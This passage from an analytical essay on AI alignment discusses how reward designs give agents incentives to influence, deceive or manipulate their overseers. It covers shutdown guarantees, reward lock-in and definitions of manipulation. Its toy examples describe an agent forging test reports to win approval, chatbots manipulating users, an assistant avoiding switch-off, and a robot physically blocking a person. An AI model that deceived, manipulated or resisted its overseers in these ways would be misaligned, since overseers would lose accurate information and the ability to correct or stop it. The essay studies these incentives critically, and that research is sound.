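Under these assumptions, every path from the data to the reward runs through one of the agent's own later actions. Changing the data can therefore raise the reward only by helping the agent choose better, which the data can do only by giving it information. Everitt and colleagues conclude in Claim 4 that a direct learner's only possible reason to influence the overseer's data is to make them more informative about the reward function she intends. Claim 5 is the equivalent for counterfactual reward functions. Under similar assumptions about the function in force, the agent's only possible reason to influence that function is to make it more informative about the one the baseline would have produced.

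Neither claim limits how the agent gets its information, so even forceful interrogation of the overseer would satisfy them.

The agent has an incentive to learn from the overseer, which doesn't require teaching her. If it knows that Ada's ratings rest on a misunderstanding, it can allow for the misunderstanding without clearing it up. The direct learner in the table knows that she gave 6 and 2 without having seen the test results, so it discounts those ratings and delivers Y. If she then objects to Y, it can discount the objection for the same reason. The agent is right in this example, but Ada doesn't have the information to distinguish it from a faulty agent that ignores her.

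The agent will sometimes teach Ada if it needs a better-informed answer from her. Suppose it has the test results but doesn't know whether she cares about speed or price, which are equally likely. If she cares about speed, design X is worth 1 and design Y is worth 9; if she cares about price, the values are reversed. Without the results, she would rate X at 6 and Y at 2 in either case. A silent agent expects to score 5 with either design. Showing her the results first lowers its score by 1, but her new ratings reveal what she cares about, so it can deliver the design worth 9 and score 8. It therefore teaches her. But if it can ask her outright which matters more, and asking lowers its score by only 0.5, it scores 8.5 and she never sees the results. Showing her invented results that forced the same choice on her would also reveal her priorities, and if that lowered its score by 0.5, the agent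 would score 8.5 too.

### When the overseer's judgment decides what ships

In the calculations so far, Ada's opinion has affected only what the agent knows or how it scores. Overseers usually have more power than that. Suppose that only the design Ada ranks first can ship, and that a design she refuses is worth nothing. The agent could also doctor the report in favour of Y, which would lead her to rate Y 10 and X 0, again at a cost of 0.5. A direct learner, which scores whatever ships by its true worth to Ada, has these options:

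| Message to Ada | Design submitted | Ada's decision | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | X | Ships it | 1 |
| Silence | Y | Refuses it | 0 |
| Honest report | Y | Ships it | 8 |
| Doctored report praising X | X | Ships it | 0.5 |
| Doctored report praising Y | Y | Ships it | 8.5 |

Every other combination ends in a refusal and scores below zero.

An agent that could not doctor a report would now do better to teach Ada than to stay silent, because Y is worth 9 to her only if she agrees to ship it. Her ranking is feedback that also changes the world, which the privacy assumption rules out. Her judgment now affects the agent's reward by a path that includes none of the agent's later actions, so Claim 4 no longer applies. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not fully hold in many contexts. The privacy assumption will fail wherever an overseer can approve,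 veto or release something herself, and that power is often why people want an overseer.

The same path gives the agent a reason to deceive Ada. Doctoring the report in favour of Y scores half a point more than telling the truth, and Ada ships the right design based on invented figures. The agent is pursuing her interests, but it deceives her because forging takes less effort. It would tell her the truth if forging took more effort than the honest report, if she needed the real figures for a later decision that the agent also cared about, or if she disliked being deceived enough to outweigh the half point and the agent had learned this. Without a condition like these, an agent that cares only about the result has no preference for honesty.

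*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines an objective as creating an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Like the test for an instrumental control incentive, this definition covers both honest and doctored reports.

A counterfactual reward function with the reporting baseline gives the same scores as direct learning in this table. It replaces only the ratings that score the outcome, so the agent still predicts that the real Ada will refuse Y if nobody tells her about the tests. A path-specific objective with the reporting baseline fails differently because it replaces Ada's judgment everywhere it has an effect, including the decision about what ships. The agent plans as though she had already read the results, so it submits Y without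 telling her about them and expects to score 9. Ada refuses it. If the agent tries again and the baseline would again have forwarded the results, it assumes she has now read them and resubmits Y. With a silent baseline, the agent correctly expects Ada to prefer X, but it then ships X, which is worth 1.

An agent that plans with a false picture of its overseer can do worse than waste a submission. *Two Problems with Causal Counterfactual Utility Indifference* (Taylor 2016) considers an agent that should pursue one goal if people press a button and another if they don't. To remove its incentive to influence the button, the designer makes it care only about rare worlds in which a hidden mechanism fixes the button's position. The agent then plans as though people's intention to press the button had no effect on whether it goes down, and it will accept losing bets that would make sense only if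 that were true. Ada's path-specific agent would similarly bet on her accepting Y.

Taylor's other problem arises in those worlds the agent cares about where people try to press the button, find it stuck and attack the agent with bombs instead. The objective gives the agent no reason to interfere with the button or with people's decision to press it, but the agent still has a reason to influence what they decide next. It might manipulate them to prevent the attack.

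### Agents that share the overseer's goals

Direct learning is also the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and an AI assistant share one reward function that only the person knows. The assistant has to work it out from what the person does. Researchers call the general form of this problem an assistance game. In such games, it is optimal for the person to teach and the assistant to learn, so the framework produces teaching by the person rather than by the assistant.

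An assistant that shares a person's goals won't necessarily keep that person informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines games in which neither side can see everything, and identifies three incentives for a perfectly aligned assistant to interfere with what the person observes. But it also proves that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even if some of its actions would count as interference on their own.

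Ada's example suggests how a single action and a whole policy can differ in this respect. If she knew that her agent always forges a report praising whichever design is really better, she could tell from a forged report which design to choose. The report deceives her only because she takes its figures at face value. The proof concerns pairs in which both sides play optimally, and a real overseer may not know her agent's policy well enough to do so.

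*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a person who can switch off an AI assistant when each may know things the other does not. Even when the person is perfectly rational, an optimal assistant sometimes avoids being switched off. More communication between them never lowers their shared payoff, but a limited channel can make the assistant defer to the person less, because it allows joint strategies that were not available before.

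A CIRL agent will sometimes manipulate the person outright. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an operator who wants one of three actions, each equally likely, and tells the agent which. The agent can first manipulate the operator so that the report shifts by one place. If the agent is confident that it understands the shift, it can correct for it, and in this example it scores more than the 2/3 it would average by leaving the operator alone and obeying. If the manipulation works differently from how the agent expected, its average falls to −2/3, which is worse than shutting down.

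Another of their examples shows that a user can get good results without having control. A chatbot's user wants either to continue the conversation or to stop it, with equal probability. One chatbot leaves the user alone and does as the user asks. Another manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Both stop exactly when the user wants them to, so both give the user an average utility of 1/2. Their results differ only if the user's wishes change. If the user simply wants the chatbot to obey, the manipulative one gives a utility of −1. Similarly, when Ada's agent wins approval for Y with forged figures, it serves her well as long as it is right about what she wants, but she has lost the information she would need to correct it.

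### Why a safety guarantee needs a vigilant overseer

Carey and Everitt's main question is when a person can rely on being able to stop an agent. In what they call a shutdown problem, the agent acts, the person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent then decides whether to obey. Let $H = 0$ stand for a request to shut down, and $S = 0$ for the agent and any other agents it has created actually shutting down. Let $U$ be the person's utility, with 0 as the neutral level. Carey and Everitt prove that the person does not lose on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[U] \geq 0$, if the following conditions hold:

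- **Obedience:** $P(S = 0 \mid \text{do}(H = 0)) = 1$. If the person requests shutdown, for whatever reason, the agent shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever $\mathbb{E}[U \mid pa^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$. Here $pa^H$ is the information the person has, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility they would get if the agent shut down.
- **Caution:** $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$. Shutting down does not leave the person below the neutral level on average. Without this condition, the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

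The proof divides the situations the person might face into two groups. In the first, letting the agent continue is worse than shutting it down, given what the person knows. A vigilant person requests shutdown in these situations and an obedient agent complies, so the person gets the utility of shutdown. In the other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown by definition. The person therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent had always shut down, which by caution would give an average utility of at least 0.

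Without vigilance, the proof fails for the first group, because the agent would obey a request but nobody makes one. Carey and Everitt show that if there is any chance of such a lapse, the person could have preferences that make the loss arbitrarily large.

Someone who knows nothing can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, but then the agent is useless. Better information about what the agent will do lets the person stay vigilant with fewer requests. The expected values in the definition depend on how the agent actually behaves, not on how the person thinks it behaves. Someone reassured by a forged report can therefore fail to be vigilant, even if they responded sensibly to what they read.

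Causal indifference, the method Taylor criticised, is a path-specific objective applied to shutdown. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \text{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \text{do}(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ is the reward for its ordinary task and $R^S$ is a reward for shutting down. Its score depends on how well it would do after each instruction, but not on which instruction it is likely to receive. It therefore prepares for both, and has a reason not to create helpers that would keep running after it stopped. But Carey and Everitt conclude that causal indifference doesn't give the agent an incentive to inform the person properly. They can prove that the method is safe only by assuming that an agent trained this way will be cautious and will ensure that the person is vigilant. The assumption about vigilance takes for granted that the person will somehow learn enough to know when to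 stop the agent.

The assumption fails in one constructed case. Manipulating the person increases the agent's task reward, and a manipulated person may not request shutdown even when they want it. The agent is indifferent to which instruction it receives, so it manipulates the person for the task reward and then obeys whatever they say. The person's average utility is −1/4, less than if the agent had shut down.

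An agent can satisfy all three conditions without being honest. Carey and Everitt point out that it might manipulate the person into being vigilant, as long as it does enough good elsewhere to make up for the harm. It could also cure cancer while manipulating the person into giving it more computing power. The guarantee covers only the person's average utility and their ability to stop the agent, so it does not rule out manipulation about anything else.

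Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that would give an agent a reason to inform the person. The agent maximises its reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, so if the person lacks the information to be vigilant, the agent must supply it or make them vigilant some other way. But the definitions of vigilance and caution both contain the person's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could build an agent to maximise it directly, and would have much less need for instructions.

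Carey and Everitt suggest methods that might bring a person close to vigilance without full knowledge of that person's values. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or developers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences. Indifference methods could remove the incentive to lie, and tools for inspecting a model's internals might detect lies. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with certainty.

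A year later, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, still listed the underlying problem as open: how to give an AI system an incentive to provide all the information an overseer needs to remain vigilant. He added that some questions about explanation have little to do with incentives, such as whether a system can share the reasons for its actions at all.

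## The argument that these designs are too conservative

An agent with nothing to gain from changing its overseer's mind will often leave her mistakes alone, as Ada's agent did under most of the designs. Cases like hers suggest a general argument against the designs, with four premises:

1. Overseers' judgments can be mistaken or immature.
2. An agent's influence can improve them, and in products such as tutors and therapy chatbots that is the purpose.
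3. Objectives that rely on a person's initial or uninfluenced judgments give up any improvement beyond what would have happened anyway.
4. That loss outweighs the protection against manipulation.

The first three premises draw on *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and three co-authors. The paper compares eight objectives and finds fault with all of them. Some reward influence that people wouldn't want, and others avoid risk so strictly that they often recommend doing nothing. The paper does not assert the fourth premise.

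### A model of people who change

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the agent's actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

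Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the states and actions as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state.

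The model measures influence against an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing, so side effects count as influence. Suppose an agent earns reward only for acting at random, and its random actions happen to shift people's views. By the paper's definition, its objective creates an incentive to influence them, because every optimal policy shifts their views. The agent has no instrumental control incentive, though, because it gains nothing from the shift. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors prefer the broader definition because accidental influence can also do harm.

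The main example is a man named Bob. At each step, a system can either expose him to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original outlook if the exposure stops. He rates the system's actions as follows.

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

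Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, or $100H - 200$ in total. Doing nothing therefore earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but showing him conspiracy theories earns more over three (100 against 30), and the gap grows with each further step.

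The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he later comes to like it. The Bob who has become a conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both reward functions, so a designer has to choose which Bob's ratings count. The designer can't make that choice from the numbers alone, because the same numbers also fit other stories in which the influence seems welcome.

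A defender of moment-by-moment ratings could reply that −100 must be too mild. If the original Bob dreaded the change, he would rate the first exposure low enough to outweigh everything that followed. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and neither has a reason to stop making his ratings more extreme.

### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

Most of the eight objectives add up ratings over time, $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and differ in which $\theta$ does the rating.

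| Objective | Whose ratings count | Influence it permits | What it forbids or gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment, $\theta_t$ | Any change that later ratings repay | Changes that lower the total, even if they improve the person's judgment |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, $\theta_H$ | Any change that leaves the person approving of what happened | Changes the person ends up regretting |
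| Initial reward | The person's at the start, $\theta_0$ | Changes that serve the person's first wishes, and efforts to keep the person as they were | Improvements that only the changed person would value |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Changes that serve the uninfluenced person's wishes | Improvements that would not have happened without the agent |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the person changes exactly as under inaction | None | All influence, good or bad, and sometimes every action |
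| Myopic reward | The person's at the present step, ignoring later ones | Changes that pay off at once, such as clickbait | Influence that takes several steps, such as teaching a complex concept |
| Privileged reward | One function the designer considers correct, $\theta^*$ | Any change that serves that function | Changes that don't serve it, even if the person wants them |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every self the person could become | Changes that every such self rates at least as highly as inaction | Changes that any one of those selves rates lower |

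Several of these objectives match familiar systems only under simplifying assumptions. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors compare the usual RLHF for chatbots to final reward, because a rater judges an answer in the state of mind that reading it produced. If the whole answer counts as a single step, RLHF looks more like the myopic objective.

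Most of the designs that remove the incentive to influence people are in the third and fourth rows. The frozen preference model and the agent that uses today's reward function correspond to initial reward. Path-specific objectives that estimate how people would have changed anyway correspond to natural shifts, as do, in effect, counterfactual reward functions with a silent baseline. A strict ban on influence is the fifth row. The third premise therefore concerns rows three to five.

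Another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that relying on people's initial ratings can still change them. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but has done nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step. The table compares his case with Bob's, assuming that Bob starts with his original outlook and that the system plans at least three steps ahead if it plans at all.

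| Objective | What the system does with Bob | What it does with Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Shows him conspiracy theories | Pushes him towards poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
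| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Privileged reward, first self | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Privileged reward, changed self | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Unambiguous desirability | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

An assistant that optimizes the man's initial reward function scores a lifetime of poetry by the standards he had when he dreamed of it, so it keeps encouraging him to write however miserable he becomes. The change in his reward function is a side effect of getting him to write, and the assistant gains nothing from it.

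An agent leaves both men alone only under the constrained objective or unambiguous desirability. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors consider inaction acceptable in both cases, so these examples count against the permissive objectives but don't show that caution has a drawback. Caution has a drawback only when a person's present judgment is bad and the agent could help.

### Mistaken judgments, and the lack of better ones to aim at

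The first premise is easy to defend, because people's behaviour reflects their tiredness, biases and errors as well as what they want. A method that learns what people want from their behaviour, and assumes that they mostly choose what they prefer, will conclude that someone wants the clickbait they click on, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. An agent that stops updating a model learned this way will act on the model's mistakes indefinitely.

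Farquhar and colleagues could accept all this and still defend their approach, because knowing that a judgment is flawed doesn't tell the designer what a better one would be. They describe writing down which user preferences are desirable as an unenviable task. In their recommender experiment, they gave no ideal score to compare the systems against because they did not understand, as designers, what desirable behaviour for user preferences would be.

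Carroll, Foote and their co-authors concede much of this. They argue that to recover what a person truly wants, designers would need either a learning method that removes every bias or feedback from someone without bias. They cite earlier proofs that no learning method can remove every bias in general. For the unbiased person, they consider the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who would have to know and perceive everything. They also doubt that each person has a single true reward function.

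But this reply is much stronger for values than for facts. Ada prefers design X because she hasn't seen the test results, and nobody needs to rank her values to check whether a report states those results correctly. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors think that a change in beliefs alone should generally not count as a change in the reward function. They mention an objective that would score events as the person would if their beliefs were correct. They also warn that separating beliefs from preferences itself requires value judgments, and that designers may often have to treat the two as one.

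An objective that protects all of an overseer's judgment from the agent's influence protects her factual errors as well as her values. The argument that these designs are too conservative is most convincing when applied to those errors. Even there, someone has to establish which beliefs are correct, which is hardest when the agent knows more than anyone who could check it.

### Products meant to change people

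Carroll, Foote and their co-authors point out that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A tutor would be useless if its pupils ended up just as they would have been without it.

However, the designs already allow some tutoring. Farquhar and colleagues protect only delicate states, and much of what a tutor teaches is not delicate. An examiner can test whether a pupil can solve a quadratic equation, so a designer can reward that skill directly while protecting the pupil's political opinions. The designer then has to separate the two, and Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

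Therapy is harder, because there may be no test of improvement apart from what the patient comes to think. Asking the patient afterwards isn't enough, as another example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, finds that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. It supports her unhealthy eating, and in the end she is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

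The same difficulty arises in the ethics of nudging, where an institution steers people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it. He suggests the stronger condition that they approve both before and after. Alice's assistant would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but presumably fail Pettigrew's.

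The coding scheme in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, counts it as a distortion when an AI changes someone's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their authentic values, such as when a user adopts its confident moral verdict without thinking it through. A reply that corrects a factual error, or challenges a claim with evidence, counts as resisting distortion. This supports the second premise, since some influence protects people's judgment. But the scheme depends on knowing which values are authentically the user's, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that designers can write those values down.

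The premise is also too weak for the argument, because it shows that influence can improve people's judgment but not that an agent with a reason to influence them will use it that way. Ada's agent had the same reason to send either report, and the doctored one earned a higher reward. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that people are more likely to trust a more strongly aligned model, so it is more likely to shape their values. Good teaching would then have more influence, and so would any remaining fault in the agent's aims.

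### Reward lock-in

The third premise is about people whose preferences would otherwise have changed, or could have. Suppose developers build a therapy chatbot for a user called Charlie. They learn a reward model from his current preferences, then train the chatbot to score well on it over long simulated conversations. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. This is reward lock-in, in which an agent keeps pursuing a person's recorded preferences, or actively preserves them, after the person has good reason to change them.

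Bob's case shows the active kind. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences. Under initial reward, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, so he remains a conspiracy theorist. If he happened to return to his original outlook, the system would show him more conspiracy theories until he was converted again, even though he would now object. Periodically retraining the model might not help, because whenever the developers asked, Bob would say he wanted things to stay as they were.

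The natural shifts objective avoids some of this by tracking how Charlie would have changed without the chatbot. If he would have begun to doubt himself within a year, the objective reflects those doubts after a year. But if he would never have doubted himself, the chatbot has no reason to encourage him to. It can match the progress he would have made alone, but people go to therapy to make more progress than that.

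Farquhar and colleagues answer that their agents don't try to keep people constant. People with such an agent still learn from friends, books and experience, and from the agent's side effects. If the agent reassesses the person before each decision, it takes into account whatever they have learned.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* supports part of this answer. It also analyzes an agent that plans again at every step using the person's current reward function, which is essentially the agent that uses today's function. That agent leaves Bob alone if he drifts back to his original outlook, and stops pushing Derek once he is an unhappy poet. But while Bob is a conspiracy theorist, it still shows him the material he wants, which prevents the drift. The agent doesn't intend to keep him as he is, but serving his preferences is enough to entrench them.

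A thought experiment in the same paper is more damaging, because the agent in it does have an incentive to keep the person unchanged. A person and a robot cook together in a video game, where someone must put three onions in a pot for each plate of soup. The person's taste for handling onions is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and their taste for delivering plates is $1-\theta$. Delivering an onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves it. At the start $\theta$ is 0, so the person enjoys only delivering plates, and the robot is rewarded according to that initial taste.

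If the person happens to put one onion in a pot, $\theta$ rises to 0.5, and they will want to spend more time on onions and less on plates. That would lower the robot's score, so the robot gains by physically blocking the person from depositing the onion, even when the onion would help the team. This prevents the person from learning from experience that they like something else.

Freezing the ratings doesn't remove this incentive, because the person's real tastes still affect their next actions, which affect the score. A path-specific objective would remove it if it also fixed the person's tastes at their default when predicting their actions, because the agent would then predict no gain from blocking the onion. The same method led Ada's agent to submit design Y without predicting that she would refuse it.

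The suggestion that people can learn from others also assumes that someone else knows what the agent knows, but Ada's agent has the only copy of the test results. The more an overseer relies on one agent for information, the less she would have learned without it, and the poorer the baseline becomes. Side effects can inform people by accident, but nothing makes them more likely to inform than to mislead.

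*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* treats the case against freezing preferences as already established in the philosophy of preference change. That case applies directly to frozen models. It has less force against an agent that keeps up with changes in the person but has no reason to cause them, because the only complaint is that the agent doesn't help the person change.

### A veto for every possible self

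Unambiguous desirability is the proposal Carroll, Foote and their co-authors make for allowing good influence without first defining it. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, with every step rated by the reward function of cognitive state $\theta$. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

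A policy passes only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes, so the full objective, ParetoUD, also requires that no other passing policy is better for some selves and worse for none.

The test does permit some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they had taken up, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. Persuading Taylor to take up either career therefore passes the test, and the objective doesn't favour one over the other.

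Agreement like this is rare where influence is controversial. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because his original self rates it −100 at every step. Even if he is already a conspiracy theorist, leaving him alone is the only policy that passes, because his original self remains a possible self. The requirement covers everyone the person could become under any policy, including selves that would exist only if the agent manipulated him. An agent with more ways of changing someone therefore needs the agreement of more possible selves.

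The same feature prevents the agent from teaching Ada. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, it stays silent and Ada gets design X. The uninformed Ada prefers X, so she rates getting the honest report and design Y as worse than inaction. So does the Ada who believes the doctored report, though she would exist only if the agent had deceived her. Either one's rating is enough to veto the lesson. Delivering Y would pass if designers counted only the ratings Ada would give with correct beliefs, but they would then have to decide which beliefs are correct, and the test was designed to avoid that kind of decision.

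The test is strict about outcomes but not about methods. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy, which Carroll, Foote and their co-authors mark as hard to assess. The objective can therefore rule out an honest report yet select a policy that frightens someone, because it compares how the results are rated, not how the agent brought them about.

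They acknowledge that inaction will be the only policy to pass in many settings, and suggest that this may be a reason to reconsider building the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes instead that robustness alone makes alignment trivial unless designers add some way of evaluating preference change. A strict rule can reject bad influence without any theory of what good influence is, but it needs at least part of such a theory to approve much good influence.

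### Whether the loss outweighs the protection

The fourth premise compares two quantities that none of these works measures. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors describe a choice between adding value conservatively, at the risk of favouring inaction, and making difficult decisions about which influence is acceptable, at the risk of getting them wrong. They are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants can make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help one another without a unified theory of how to treat someone who changes. This comparison may not hold for an AI assistant trained to produce whatever its user will rate highest, because people who help a friend are not usually shaped that way.

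Giving up the protection also has a drawback, since the agent is again rewarded by ratings it can change. This can go wrong even when all of a person's selves agree. In one example, a person in their first cognitive state rates inaction 5 and influence 0. Influence moves them to a second state, in which they rate inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. But over two steps, an agent maximising real-time reward earns 10 by doing nothing twice and 25 by influencing the person and then doing nothing. It therefore chooses influence, against the preference of both selves, because the second self rates everything higher.

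A rough calculation shows what the premise requires. Suppose that of all the influence a looser design would permit, a share $q$ is manipulation, with an average loss of $L$, and the rest is teaching, with an average gain of $B$. Loosening the design pays if $(1-q)B > qL$, or

$$\frac{L}{B} < \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If one attempt in fifty is manipulation, the design is worthwhile as long as manipulation does less than 49 times as much harm as teaching does good. If one attempt in five is manipulation, the limit falls to 4 times. But $q$ depends on the training. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, training taught the model to recognise the few users it could exploit, so a low rate of manipulation before training is poor evidence of a low rate afterwards.

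The ratio $L/B$ may also be large, because manipulation tends to remove the means of correcting it, whereas an overseer who misses a lesson can still learn it later. Alice is satisfied and Bob wants more conspiracy theories, so asking them again confirms the result. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) offers some evidence of severe harm, citing recent clinical reports of delusions associated with AI, in which long conversations with language models shifted people's convictions. But clinical reports can't show how common such cases are or how long they last, and the same paper describes modern AI agents' ability to reshape preferences as poorly understood.

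This asymmetry doesn't always hold, though. Lock-in confirms itself as manipulation does, since Bob the conspiracy theorist gives the same answer whether the system converted him or kept him in the beliefs he already had. A missed chance to teach can also be impossible to make up for. If Ada ships the wrong design, or an overseer doesn't know enough to request a shutdown in time, learning the truth the next day doesn't help.

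The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for factual errors that an independent check could expose, when the decision is hard to reverse and the overseer has no other source of information. A design that gives the agent no reason to speak up in that situation gives up a lot to avoid a risk that the check would reduce. The premise is weakest for political or moral views, where people have other influences and nobody can say which change would be an improvement.

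## What separates teaching and honest persuasion from manipulation

A designer who wants to let teaching through needs a way to recognise manipulation, but philosophers don't agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and offers counterexamples to all three. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) organises the possible definitions around incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

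Ada's agent had an incentive to influence her with either report, so incentives can't distinguish the two. Manipulation also doesn't require an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that a randomly initialised system could, by an extraordinary fluke, behave as manipulatively as possible. The other features are better candidates for telling the reports apart. So are the truth of what the agent tells Ada, whether it influences her through her reasoning, and whether she would approve of that influence.

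### True statements that mislead

Telling only the truth, the simplest test for honest persuasion, doesn't rule out manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues note, a person who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent crashes, all of them real.

A variant of Ada's case, again with made-up numbers, shows how far true statements can mislead. Suppose Ada thinks it 50% likely that design X is sound. A sound design passes any given test with probability 0.9, an unsound one with probability 0.3, and the tests are independent. The agent has run ten tests and X has passed three. Each pass multiplies the odds that X is sound by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. With all ten results, the odds are

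$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times 3^3 \times \left(\frac{1}{7}\right)^7 = \frac{27}{823{,}543},$$

or about 1 to 30,500. If the agent shows Ada only the three passes and she takes them for the whole record, the last factor disappears and the odds become 27 to 1 in favour of X.

| What the agent shows Ada | What she believes about the selection | Her probability that X is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | These are all the results | 96% |
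| Three passes | The agent ran ten tests and shows three passes whenever it has them | 62% |
| One pass and two failures | These are a fair sample | 6% |
| All ten results | There was no selection | 0.003% |

Every result in the table is genuine. Ada's arithmetic in the top row is correct given what she believes, but she is wrong about how the agent chose what to show her. If she knew its rule, she would learn little from the same three passes, because an unsound design would usually get three passes in ten too.

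Selection alone isn't the problem, since any report shorter than its data leaves something out, and three results in roughly the right proportion bring Ada most of the way to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar difficulty with framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Because a surgeon has to mention one figure first, some defenders of nudging conclude that deliberately choosing the more persuasive one can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia replies that passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle anyone to shove a rival out of the door.

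Honest teaching can include false statements. For example, a chemistry teacher might tell beginners that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, to prepare them for a more accurate model.

A designer could instead ask whether the whole message leaves Ada closer to the truth. This standard handles the three selected passes, but it would also allow a well-meant lie. In the original example, a forged report praising Y would bring Ada's ratings much closer to what the two designs are worth to her. But she would also believe made-up test results, and might rely on them in her next decision. So her reasons need to be accurate as well as her conclusion.

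### How much the agent has to disclose

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Carroll and colleagues also think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call known influence persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if not.

Nagging is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. If Ada's agent asked her to approve Y every ten minutes until she gave in, it would hide nothing. People commonly call that manipulative, as they do guilt trips and peer pressure. It isn't coercion in the usual sense, because Ada could go on refusing. Radim Belohrad proposes that manipulators hide their real intentions, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone makes the intention obvious.

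The criterion does better with the three selected passes, provided it specifies what the agent must disclose. Ada knows that the agent is showing her test results, and she may know that it wants her to approve X, but she doesn't know that it left out seven failures. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single requirement would suit every context, because people can be ignorant of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or whether it is running at all. If ignorance of any of these made an influence covert, even the honest report would be covert, since nobody fully understands how a large AI model produces its output. Asking people whether they noticed the influence is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

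### Reasons, feelings and trust

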